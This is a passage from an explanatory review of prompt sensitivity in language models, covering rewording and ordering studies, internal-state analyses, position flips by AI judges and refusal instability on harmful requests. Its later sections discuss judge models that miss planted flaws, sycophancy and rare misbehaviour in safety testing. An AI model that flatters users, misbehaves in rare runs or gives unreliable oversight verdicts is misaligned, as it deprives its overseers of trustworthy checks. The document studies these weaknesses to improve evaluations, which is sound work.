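In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to score how well a robot in a video had carried out an instruction, such as putting a radish in a bowl. They kept the video fixed and reworded the instruction. The table shows how often a model scored the same video as a success under one wording and a failure under another.

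| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action restated as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15.3% | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 20.3% | 22.8% | 25.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.9% | 16.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.8% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

The largest Qwen model was no steadier than the smallest. It uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, and Qin and colleagues found models of this type more sensitive than others, but model type can't explain the rise in Gemma. Every rate in the last column is a multiple of 1/140, allowing for rounding, so the scores apparently come from 140 videos. That gives each score a margin of error of about 7 points, so the differences between the Qwen models are uncertain.

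Explicit reasoning didn't reliably help in Jeung and colleagues' tests either, and sometimes increased the contradictions. RoboReward, a small model trained on robot videos with known scores, did far better. It also judged more accurately, so its consistency didn't come from giving every video the same mark.

Model size and reasoning seem to help most on problems with a definite answer that a strong model can work out, and less on judgements of degree. This pattern is tentative because the studies used different models and made different changes. *Humanity's First Exam* is a partial exception, since its questions have clear answers but the best current models still fail some of them on repeated tries.

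### Where models still answer directly

Models still commonly answer without written reasoning where speed or cost matters. A filter that checks every message on a website may need only one token per message, and reasoning could make it many times more expensive. Jev and the other models that choose directly also suit such uses, but they were the most sensitive to order in Song and colleagues' tests.

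Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, rate 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. They used 16 rating scales and two kinds of prompt, which produced nearly 1.9 million ratings, and ran every model at its lowest reasoning level. Changing one feature of the scale, such as running it from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, moved about 20% of the texts into a different category, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". Some of this is unavoidable rounding, since a three-point scale can't express a score of 0.3 out of 1. Detailed scoring criteria didn't reduce the sensitivity. More reasoning did in the open models, but it is expensive for research that scores this many texts.

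## What measurements inside the model say about fragile processing

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn what went wrong when its answer changed. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, they can record the internal states, overwrite them, and read the scores of answers the model didn't choose. Four studies from 2026 used this access to examine rewording and repetition. They mainly measured the first token after the prompt, before any written reasoning, and their largest models had 72 billion parameters. Their results are therefore a limited guide to the strongest current models, which reason before they answer and can't be inspected this way by outsiders.

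### Three kinds of fragility

"Fragile processing" could mean at least three things, and each would leave different evidence.

| Kind of fragility | What happens inside the model | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Something in the prompt never reaches the position where the model needs it | Supplying it there makes answers more accurate, not just different |
| Near-tie | Two answers have almost the same score, so a small change can reverse them | Answers change where the scores are close and hold where they are far apart |
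| Different computation | The model works out the answer in a different way for each wording | Internal steps differ between wordings even when one answer is far ahead |

A better prompt format can fix missing information. When two answers are nearly tied, the result should be treated as undecided, however confidently the model words it. Testers would have the most trouble if the model used a different computation for each wording, because success with one wording would then be weak evidence of success with the next. Different computations are not necessarily a fault, since a person can add a column of numbers from the top or from the bottom and get the same total. In Tao's tests, the more accurate models tended to have internal states that differed more between orders.

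Ok and Lee provide the best evidence for missing information. They lowered accuracy by blocking the options from attending to the passage, and recovered some lost accuracy by copying in internal states from the better order. Song and colleagues compared only the options that models chose, so their results can't show whether an answer changed because two options were nearly tied or because the model computed it differently.

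### How a near-tie tips

Before a model samples a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two answers are in play and the leader's score is higher by *g*, the leader's probability is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*</sup>).

When two answers' scores differ by 0.2, the leading answer has a probability of 55%. If a new wording changes the gap from 0.2 to −0.1, that probability drops to 47.5% and the other answer takes the lead. When the gap is 3, the leading answer has a probability of 95%, and the same change of 0.3 lowers it only to 94%.

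Whether an answer changes therefore depends on both the size of the nudge and the size of the gap. If a change of wording nudges two models equally, the one with wider gaps will change fewer answers. This may partly explain why larger models often seem less sensitive. It also fits Jev's preference for the first option, which appeared only when its confidence was low.

### Internal states that drift apart

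Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They gave the models 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, in 12 templates. For each pair of equivalent prompts, they compared the internal states at each layer and the final log probability of the correct letter.

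If Δ*h* is the difference between the two states, and ∇ is the gradient, which describes how strongly the log probability responds to small changes in the state, then approximately

Δ log *P* = ∇ · Δ*h*, so |Δ log *P*| ≤ ‖∇‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖.

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the difference between the two outputs. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance between the states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the bound rose with it. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose states for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models move the states for equivalent prompts apart, so the outputs need not agree.

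A high upper bound allows a large difference but doesn't guarantee one, because the states could differ greatly in directions that hardly affect the answer. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled every state in that network to length 1, which limits the distance between any two states to 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. States in language models usually grow longer as each layer adds to them, so the distance between two states could increase with depth even if the angle between them stayed the same.

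The distances do seem somewhat informative. Typos usually moved the states furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. These changes ranked in broadly the same order by lost accuracy in Brittlebench. Within each model family, models with a higher average ceiling also switched between right and wrong answers more often, although each family had only two or three models.

Liu and Chu also overwrote one prompt's state at a chosen layer with the equivalent prompt's state and let the model continue. Without this change, the log probabilities under the two prompts differed by 2.49 on average in Qwen1.5-4B, roughly a factor of 12 in probability. Overwriting the state a quarter of the way through the layers cut the difference to 1.66, and overwriting it three-quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, or a factor of about 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

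This intervention goes beyond correlation by showing that the differences pass through these late states, but they would have to. Making two prompts share a late state is almost certain to make their outputs more alike, even if that state is copied from an unrelated question. The intervention doesn't show whether a model that kept equivalent prompts closer together would answer more reliably.

Templates explained more of the variation in the correct letter's score than the questions did, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But in this analysis, a template's effect includes only shifts that it causes across all questions, and such shifts need not change any answers. Suppose one template ends with "Answer:", and the model gives A 60% and B 30%. Another template ends after the last option, so the model is likely to begin with another word and gives A only 6% and B 3%. The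 log probability of A has fallen by 2.3, nearly as much as the average difference in Qwen1.5-4B, but A is still twice as likely as B.

Only four of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", so shifts of this kind are likely. Consistent with this, Liu and Chu found that the log probabilities of wrong letters moved about as much as those of correct ones. The problem that Hua and colleagues identified in grading by first-token probabilities also affects measurements inside the model.

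The study shows that changing a prompt's wording can greatly change the internal states and scores of small models, which is consistent with a different computation for each wording. It can't show how many answers were near-ties, because Liu and Chu tracked one token's probability at a time and didn't measure the gap between the options.

### Word combinations that change their effect

Qin and colleagues argue that the distance between states is a poor measure of sensitivity. They compared 15 models with their instruction-trained versions. Almost all the trained versions were less sensitive on Qin and colleagues' own measure, but the distance between final states was smaller in only nine of the 15 pairs. The comparison assumes that their measure is the right one, so it is stronger evidence that the two measures give different results than that either one is better.

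Their measure, which they call interactions, describes how combinations of words contribute to an answer. The researchers hide some of the words in a question and its options and record the score *v*, the log of the odds that the model gives the correct answer. For two words *a* and *b*, the interaction is

*I* = *v*(*a* and *b*) − *v*(*a* only) − *v*(*b* only) + *v*(neither).

Qin and colleagues give the example of "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. Suppose the score for that meaning is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "green" visible, 0.2 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both. The interaction is 1.2, which neither word could have contributed alone. For a larger set of words *S*, the formula adds and subtracts the scores for every subset *S*′:

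*I<sub>S</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*′⊆*S*</sub> (−1)<sup>|*S*|−|*S*′|</sup> *v*(*S*′).

The interactions add up exactly to the model's score, whichever words are hidden, and a few per cent of them account for most of the score.

In one example, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS" changed the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The value for the combination of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the value for the combination of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which had supported the right answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

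The five templates in the main tests differed only in details such as capitals, colons and brackets. Qin and colleagues counted an interaction as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the answer changed, about half of the important interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. When the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions were still unstable in the individual cases they examined.

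Of the four studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that the model computes differently for each wording, because the contributions changed even when no answer did. Such a difference would also explain how a model can pass a test under two templates and fail it under a third.

However, Qin and colleagues calculated the interactions from the model's outputs, so they didn't observe the computation itself. Most of those outputs were responses to sentences with some words replaced by a special token. Models may react erratically to such sentences, and changing the template could alter those reactions without affecting how the model handles a complete question.

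The formula can also magnify small changes. An interaction among *k* words combines 2<sup>*k*</sup> scores. If a new template shifted each score by an independent random amount of about 0.1, the interaction would typically shift by 0.1 × 2<sup>*k*/2</sup>, which is 0.2 for two words but 3.2 for ten. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and that instruction training, greater model size and worked examples mainly stabilized interactions among few words. They take this to mean that models have difficulty learning stable complex patterns. Some of the difference in stability could come from the arithmetic, although the researchers excluded weak interactions and chose a form of the calculation that limits the number of strong ones.

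Across the 50 models, those with less stable interactions also gave less consistent answers. This correlation can't show that unstable interactions cause answers to change, since a weaker model could have both unstable interactions and more near-ties between possible answers.

### A repeated word helps nearby and can hurt later

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found that extra copies of a text can also hinder a model's use of it. This conflicts with the left-to-right explanation, under which a second copy of a prompt should do no harm because it only adds chances to use the same words. Wang gave models a single noun up to 30 times in a row and measured the probability that they would produce that noun next. The prediction came directly after the copies in one condition and at the end of a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", in the other.

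In three models, Wang measured the noun's probability directly after the copies. It rose with each increase in the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies. When measured after the new clause, the probability usually rose at first and then fell as the number of copies increased. The table gives the average probability after the new clause for six of the 13 models tested this way.

| Model | Copies with the highest probability | Probability at that point | Probability after 30 copies |
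|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 66.8% | 37.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The fall in Qwen2.5-14B is equivalent to a shift of about 1.4 against the noun on the logit scale. A shift of that size against the leading answer would reverse a choice between two answers if the leader's probability was below about 80%.

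The average probability began to fall before 30 copies in 12 of Wang's 13 models, and in 30 of 42 further tests in Spanish, Chinese, German and French. These averages are better evidence than Wang's report of a decline in all 13 models, which relies on a statistic that almost guarantees that result. For each word, Wang subtracted the probability after 30 copies from the highest probability at any number of copies, including 30. The difference can't be negative, and its average is above zero unless every word peaks at 30. SmolLM2-1.7B had an average "drop" of 14% by this measure even though its average probability was highest after 30 copies.

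To find the cause, Wang tested four models with other text in place of the 30 copies of the noun. The noun's probability was 4% to 26% after the 30 copies, 1% to 3% after words related in meaning, and below 0.1% after random words, an unrelated repeated word, or no text. Wang concludes that exact repetition causes the effect. The comparison shows why the noun becomes probable, since a model is unlikely to produce a word that isn't in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why the probability falls between three copies and 30. Explaining that would require a test that keeps three copies and adds 27 other words.

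The attention measurements are evidence against missing information as the cause. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the final position gave about 11% of its attention to the repeated block with three copies and 47% with 30, while the noun became less likely. This share also rose in the other two left-to-right models that Wang examined. The noun was therefore still available to the final position, but the model used it differently as the copies accumulated. This fits a different computation better than either of the other kinds of fragility. But the measurements cover only ten words in four models. Wang also didn't alter the attention to test whether the prediction would change, so the increased attention to the block may not have contributed to the decline.

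These results are compatible with the gains from prompt repetition. The noun's average probability peaked at three or more copies in 11 of the 13 models, and Leviathan and colleagues used only two or three. A repeated prompt also contains much more than one word. When Wang stated the noun as the answer at the start of the prompt, the decline shrank by at least three-quarters in the three models where it persisted. The study suggests that further copies will eventually stop helping, but results from one-word prompts can't establish how many copies of a real prompt would be too many.

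### When a repeated assertion changes the answer

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, repeated a claim instead of a question. They gave six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters a question, then a sentence such as "'Five' is true" repeated up to 1,000 times, and then asked for the answer. Unlike the other prompt changes in this report, this one adds a claim that can reasonably influence the answer.

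Hu and colleagues prove that, for a common type of model and under certain assumptions, each further copy of a repeated block has less effect, and the model's internal state approaches a limit. This happens because attention computes a weighted average, which settles at a fixed value as the block fills more of the input. The gap between the original answer and the asserted one therefore also settles, and the sign of the final gap determines whether the answer changes.

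A simple model shows how this can produce different outcomes from the same assertion. Suppose *N* copies of the assertion shift the gap towards the asserted answer by 3*N*/(*N* + 4), which stays below 3 however large *N* is.

| Original answer's lead | Effect of repeating the assertion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | The answer changes after one copy, which pulls by 0.6 |
| 2 | Eight copies produce an exact tie, and the ninth changes the answer |
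| 4 | The answer never changes |

Hu and colleagues found that some answers flipped at once, some flipped only after many copies, and some never flipped. This supports the near-tie explanation, if we add that some nudges have a maximum size. It also means that an answer that stays the same after a few repetitions might still flip after more.

They then estimated the limit from the models' internal states and used its sign to predict whether the answer would change. Averaged over the six models, the predictions were right 80% to 86% of the time, depending on the number of copies and on whether the original and asserted answers were correct.

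When 500 copies of a wrong claim followed a question Falcon3-7B had answered correctly, the predictions were right 93.3% of the time, which is about as accurate as always guessing the most common outcome. The paper also reports an F1 score, a second measure of accuracy that depends on how common each outcome is, and the two figures together imply that more than 90% of these cases had the same outcome. The method also uses internal states from a run that already contains hundreds of copies, so it is closer to explaining an answer than to forecasting one from the original question.

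The proof also implies that as the copies multiply, the attention on everything outside them, including the question, shrinks towards zero. Hu and colleagues describe the limit as dependent on the question, but in their proof the final state depends only on the repeated claim and the text after it. The question only determines which two answers they compare. An answer that withstood endless repetition would therefore show only that the model favours that word or letter in general, not that it was sure of the answer to the question. At 1,000 copies, the question may still have considerable influence, since some layers had not fully settled by then.

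## Whether the effects reach AI judges and safety tests

In most of the tests so far, a model answered questions. Developers also use models to oversee other models, for example by having one judge which of two replies is better. They also test what values a model expresses, how it tends to act, and whether it refuses harmful requests. In this work, trivial changes to a prompt matter most when someone acts on a single verdict or refusal without checking it.

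### How swapping two replies reverses a verdict

A judge that compares two replies reads both in one prompt, so one must come first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) says a position flip occurs when the judge changes which reply it prefers after the two are swapped. A judge that always picks the first reply will prefer A in one order and B in the other. Hua and colleagues' judge avoided this problem because it marked each reply separately.

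In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), judges had to pick the correct one of two formal mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. It was right in both orders for 59.8% of pairs, in only one order for 35.1%, and in neither for 5.1%.

| | Right when the correct proof comes second | Wrong when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
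| Right when the correct proof comes first | 59.8% | 25.2% |
| Wrong when it comes first | 9.9% | 5.1% |

The verdict changed on 35.1% of the pairs, 25.2% in one direction and 9.9% in the other. Chance should change about as many verdicts in each direction, so order probably accounts for at least the 15.3-point difference. The other changes could come from chance or from order effects that cancel out.

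Testers often know only a judge's flip rate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calculates how much of that rate chance could explain. Suppose a judge prefers one reply and picks it with an independent probability *p* in each order. Its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first reply with probability *q*, they disagree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is at least 50%. A flip rate well above 50% therefore suggests that the judge follows position. By this model, a Gemma judge picked the first reply about 88% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 79%. Below 50%, chance and a milder preference for one position can produce the same flip rate, so the tester has to resend pairs in the same order to tell them apart.

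### Measurements on recent judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 17 judges at temperature 0 several times on each pair of replies and also swapped their order. The table shows six of the judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one reply is objectively correct. The middle column is an upper limit, calculated from how often individual verdicts matched the majority.

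| Judge | Two runs in the same order disagree (at most) | Verdict changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.6% | 36.7% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, swapping the order of the replies changed no more verdicts than chance could have, even though Norman and colleagues had turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. For Qwen 3 8B, nearly all the changes in verdict came from the order of the replies. A tester who only repeated the same prompts, without swapping the replies, would have rated Qwen 3 8B among the most reliable judges in the study.

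A judge can also change many verdicts when the order changes, even if it favours neither position on average. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes after reading arguments for both parties. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning found for the party listed first 51.3% of the time, but swapping the order reversed 57.8% of its decisions. The reversal rate was 31.0% for the same model with medium reasoning, 17.2% for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, and 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are consistent with a sample of 116 disputes, so each has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points.

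Flip rates can also be high where quality is partly a matter of taste. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare replies containing advertising. Their average error rate when the order of the replies was swapped was 31.4%, and the best judge's was 24.4%. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve judges compare replies in seven languages on criteria such as naturalness. The judges favoured the first position, and the effect varied by criterion and language.

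### Nearly identical research proposals

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test of recent judges in *Tampered ML*. They took experiments from published machine learning papers and had a model plant one methodological flaw in each, such as tuning one method more than its rival. The median edit changed 2% of a text of about 1,050 words. Judges compared the original and flawed designs twice, once in each order, and chose the sounder one each time, usually with reasoning set high.

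Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the 1,858 pairs. On 871 pairs, or 47%, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. Claude Opus 4.7 had this split result on 23% of pairs, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had it on 14%. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9% of the pairs.

Opus 4.6 thus changed about 2% of its verdicts on JudgeBench and 47% here. The difficulty of the pairs probably explains the gap. The two designs were almost the same, and Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders. A lack of reasoning can't be the cause, since the model reasoned here but not on JudgeBench. A judge that is consistent on an ordinary benchmark may therefore still change its verdicts on the close calls people most want help with.

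Some of this inconsistency is probably chance, because each judge saw each pair only once in each order. A judge with an independent 66% chance of being right each time would be right in both orders on 44% of pairs, almost exactly Opus 4.6's score. But chance doesn't explain why, when models were right in only one order, it was often the order with the sound design first. Several models also reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even on pairs they got right both times.

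Ebadian and colleagues checked whether judges that were right in only one of the two orders had simply guessed. They had Claude Opus 4.7 compare the judges' reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 92.0% of the cases where Opus 4.6 chose correctly in one order but picked the flawed design in the other, its reasoning for the correct choice had identified the flaw and why it mattered. Judges sometimes noticed a flaw and then excused it as standard practice, or treated the flawed design as more rigorous because it gave more detail. This is strong evidence that a correct verdict may be unstable even when the judge can give the right reason for it.

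Some of the planted flaws were not real flaws. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a sample judged by human reviewers with graduate training. Among the reviewed pairs that the three strongest models in the review all failed, only 66% were valid. A judge that changes its verdict on a pair with no clear answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Judging both orders, and what it costs

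The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree, which doubles the number of requests. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule on five judges. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversational replies with human preferences, the rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one reply is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

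The loss on LLMBar is largely due to the scoring. Every pair there has a right answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. If a judge is right in only one order, a single request has an even chance of giving the right verdict, but the tie rule always gives a tie. On MT-Bench, people sometimes rated a pair as a tie, so a tie could be correct.

With this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench comparisons, including any that it called ties in both orders. Soumik reduced this to 12.5% by having the judge reason step by step and score each reply against a list of criteria before giving its verdict. Agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. A better prompt can therefore reduce how often the two orders produce different verdicts.

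Recording a tie also mixes pairs that the judge rates as equal with pairs on which its verdicts conflict. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) keeps pairs without a stable winner as a separate set and reports them alongside the ranking. The tester can then send those pairs to a person or another judge.

Taking a vote over many requests costs even more. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 deliberately close pairs of replies 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time.

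Another option is to have the judge score each reply separately, so that there is no order to swap. When Ebadian and colleagues tried this, every judge was 4 to 19 points less accurate than in single comparisons. Claude Opus 5 did best, giving the sounder design the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of research proposals often see only one version, so the lower accuracy from separate scoring may be closer to what a judge would achieve in practice.

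The harm from unstable verdicts depends on how people use them. If a developer compares two chatbots over thousands of pairs of replies and randomizes which chatbot's reply comes first, a judge's preference for the first position favours neither chatbot. It mostly adds noise, which shrinks as the number of pairs grows. If one chatbot's replies always come first, the preference biases the result in that chatbot's favour. Averaging doesn't help when a single verdict decides a case, such as whether a proposed safety experiment goes ahead. Researchers have shown that recent judges can miss planted flaws and reverse their verdicts on close pairs. It is reasonable to worry that such errors would let bad research through in a real laboratory, but the researchers didn't measure whether they do.

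### Tests of opinions and tendencies

Many evaluations ask a model about politics or values and treat its replies as evidence of what it "believes". In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared such questions with ones that have a fixed answer. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. The fixed-answer questions came from MMLU and two other sets, and the questions about politics or values came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey.

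For each question and type of change, consistency is the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. It averaged 84.9% on objective questions and 78.7% on belief-style ones.

| Change to the prompt | Consistency, objective questions | Consistency, belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Format, such as spacing and layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
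| Option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The figures for option order may be misleading. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substitute labels back to the original letters, so that "1" and "A" count as the same answer, but they don't describe a similar step for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that chose the same option in every order would look inconsistent. The 48.5% for objective questions is suspiciously low, given that GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice on only a fifth of MMLU questions in Hanna and Feng's test.

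Without the option-order results, average consistency is 91.0% on objective questions and 86.3% on belief-style ones, so the gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.6. Most of the remaining gap comes from format, labels and paraphrasing, while synonyms made almost no difference.

Near-ties between options could explain the remaining gap. A model often strongly favours one answer to a factual question, but it may have no strong preference between "agree" and "strongly agree". The consistency measure also counts a switch between those two answers as a full change, though it would barely affect a political score. The measure doesn't show whether the changes cancel out over a whole questionnaire either. The study gives good reason to distrust a single answer about values, but it doesn't establish that a model's overall political position would move.

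Unlike these surveys, tests of honesty or misbehaviour often examine free text or a series of actions instead of a choice among labelled options, so the format and label effects that Kamal and colleagues found may not carry over. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) report that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users against the evidence, varies with how researchers construct the task. But a different task can change much more than the wording, so this isn't evidence that a trivial edit would have the same effect. It plausibly would where the model is close to undecided. To demonstrate this, a tester would need to find that rewording the prompts changes the measured rate more than resending them unchanged does.

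### Requests refused on some runs and answered on others

Refusals can change even when the request stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

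Several sources of variation contribute to that range, including changes in temperature. Across five runs at the same temperature, the label changed on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and on 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some changes were only between a refusal and partial help. When Larsen used just two labels, the average share of requests with a label change fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

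The judge also caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five runs on 154 requests, but the judge labeled that text inconsistently for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on only one of 643 such requests. Inconsistent labeling therefore can't explain most of the variation in Llama, but safety testers should check for it before attributing variation to the model.

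Most of the unstable cases involved requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall figures are therefore a poor guide to how often responses to the most dangerous requests are unstable. Larger current models may also behave differently.

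A single run gives a fairly accurate overall refusal rate, though it can't show which requests the model refuses reliably. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single label matched the most common of a request's 20 labels 92.5% of the time. At that level of agreement, the refusal rate over 876 requests would vary by chance with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

### Behaviour that occurs once in a hundred runs

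Some behaviour is dangerous even if it's rare. If a model has an independent chance *r* of misbehaving on each run, the chance that it never misbehaves in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows this chance for behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs.

| Number of runs | Chance of never seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Not seeing a behaviour in 100 runs is therefore weak evidence that it never occurs. Even after 300 runs without it, a tester can conclude only that its rate is probably below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million uses in similar situations would produce about 10,000 incidents.

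None of this depends on prompt sensitivity. A model unaffected by wording and order could still misbehave in 1% of runs, and testers would need just as many samples to detect it. The obvious objection to citing prompt sensitivity as a reason to distrust safety tests is that rare behaviour calls for more samples and better scenarios anyway.

Testing a model in many situations can reveal more problems than testing it repeatedly in one. Suppose a model misbehaves every time in 1% of realistic situations and never in the others. Running one randomly chosen situation 100 times would miss the problem 99% of the time, because every run would give the same result. Running 100 different randomly chosen situations once each would miss it about 37% of the time.

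Measuring rare behaviour also requires an accurate judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and the true rate of misbehaviour is 1%, about half of the runs it flags will be harmless, so someone has to read the flagged runs before reporting a rate.

Prompt sensitivity affects how testers should divide their runs between wordings. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs under one wording of a scenario and in 5% under another. A tester who uses the first wording for all 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. With 50 runs of each, that chance falls to 7%.

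## Whether evaluations should report sensitivity, and how

Developers usually publish one score from one set-up. They could also publish how much the score and the individual answers vary across different wordings or orders, but they would need to do more runs and choose which changes to try.

### The case for reporting

Different instructions can favour different models, so a ranking from one prompt may not hold under another. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 16 open models on reworded instructions, using about 240 per task for simple language tasks from the LMENTRY benchmark and about 175 per task for harder ones from BIG-bench Hard. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every instruction ranks the models identically and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. *W* was 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and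 0.63 to 0.87 on the harder ones.

Some of that disagreement probably comes from grading. In a smaller test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words was longer, and 70% when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would score about 50%, so the grading script probably rejected most replies to the version without quotation marks because of their format.

A benchmark's own wording can also inflate scores. In 72.5% of cases, four OpenAI models scored higher with the original LMENTRY instructions than their estimated average across all the paraphrases. For the oldest of the four, the original wording added 21 points on average. People who phrased these tasks in their own words would usually have got worse results than the benchmark suggested.

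Reporting sensitivity would also make it harder for a developer to pick a flattering set-up unnoticed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Within about a day, Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on a set of hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Readers can't tell whether a developer corrected a figure or chose the better result unless they know the number of runs and the settings behind each figure.

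OpenAI also stated in its post that its scores were the highest achieved at any reasoning effort. As with Nguyen's modified agents, the highest of several results tends to overestimate performance, even if the settings are equally good.

### The case against a general duty

Cost is the most obvious objection. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main tests partly because running the whole set on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars. Short-answer tests on open models are much cheaper. Each run took Romanou and colleagues 5 to 15 minutes on one chip, and the total was about 300 hours of chip time. But a test in which an agent works on each task for hours may be too expensive to run even twice.

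The choice and number of changes are also arbitrary. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. The count of distinct answers can never fall as a tester adds prompts, and resending the original question would raise it too, yet the paper treats the increase as a sign that the paraphrases were good. Two developers who choose different paraphrases could publish sensitivity figures that are no more comparable than their scores.

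Supporters of reporting can answer part of this objection. Mizrahi and colleagues had a model write their paraphrases, and human checkers rejected 10% of those for LMENTRY and about 16% for BIG-bench Hard. Removing them hardly changed the models' rankings by average or maximum performance. A few bad paraphrases therefore need not distort a comparison, but that doesn't settle which valid paraphrases to include.

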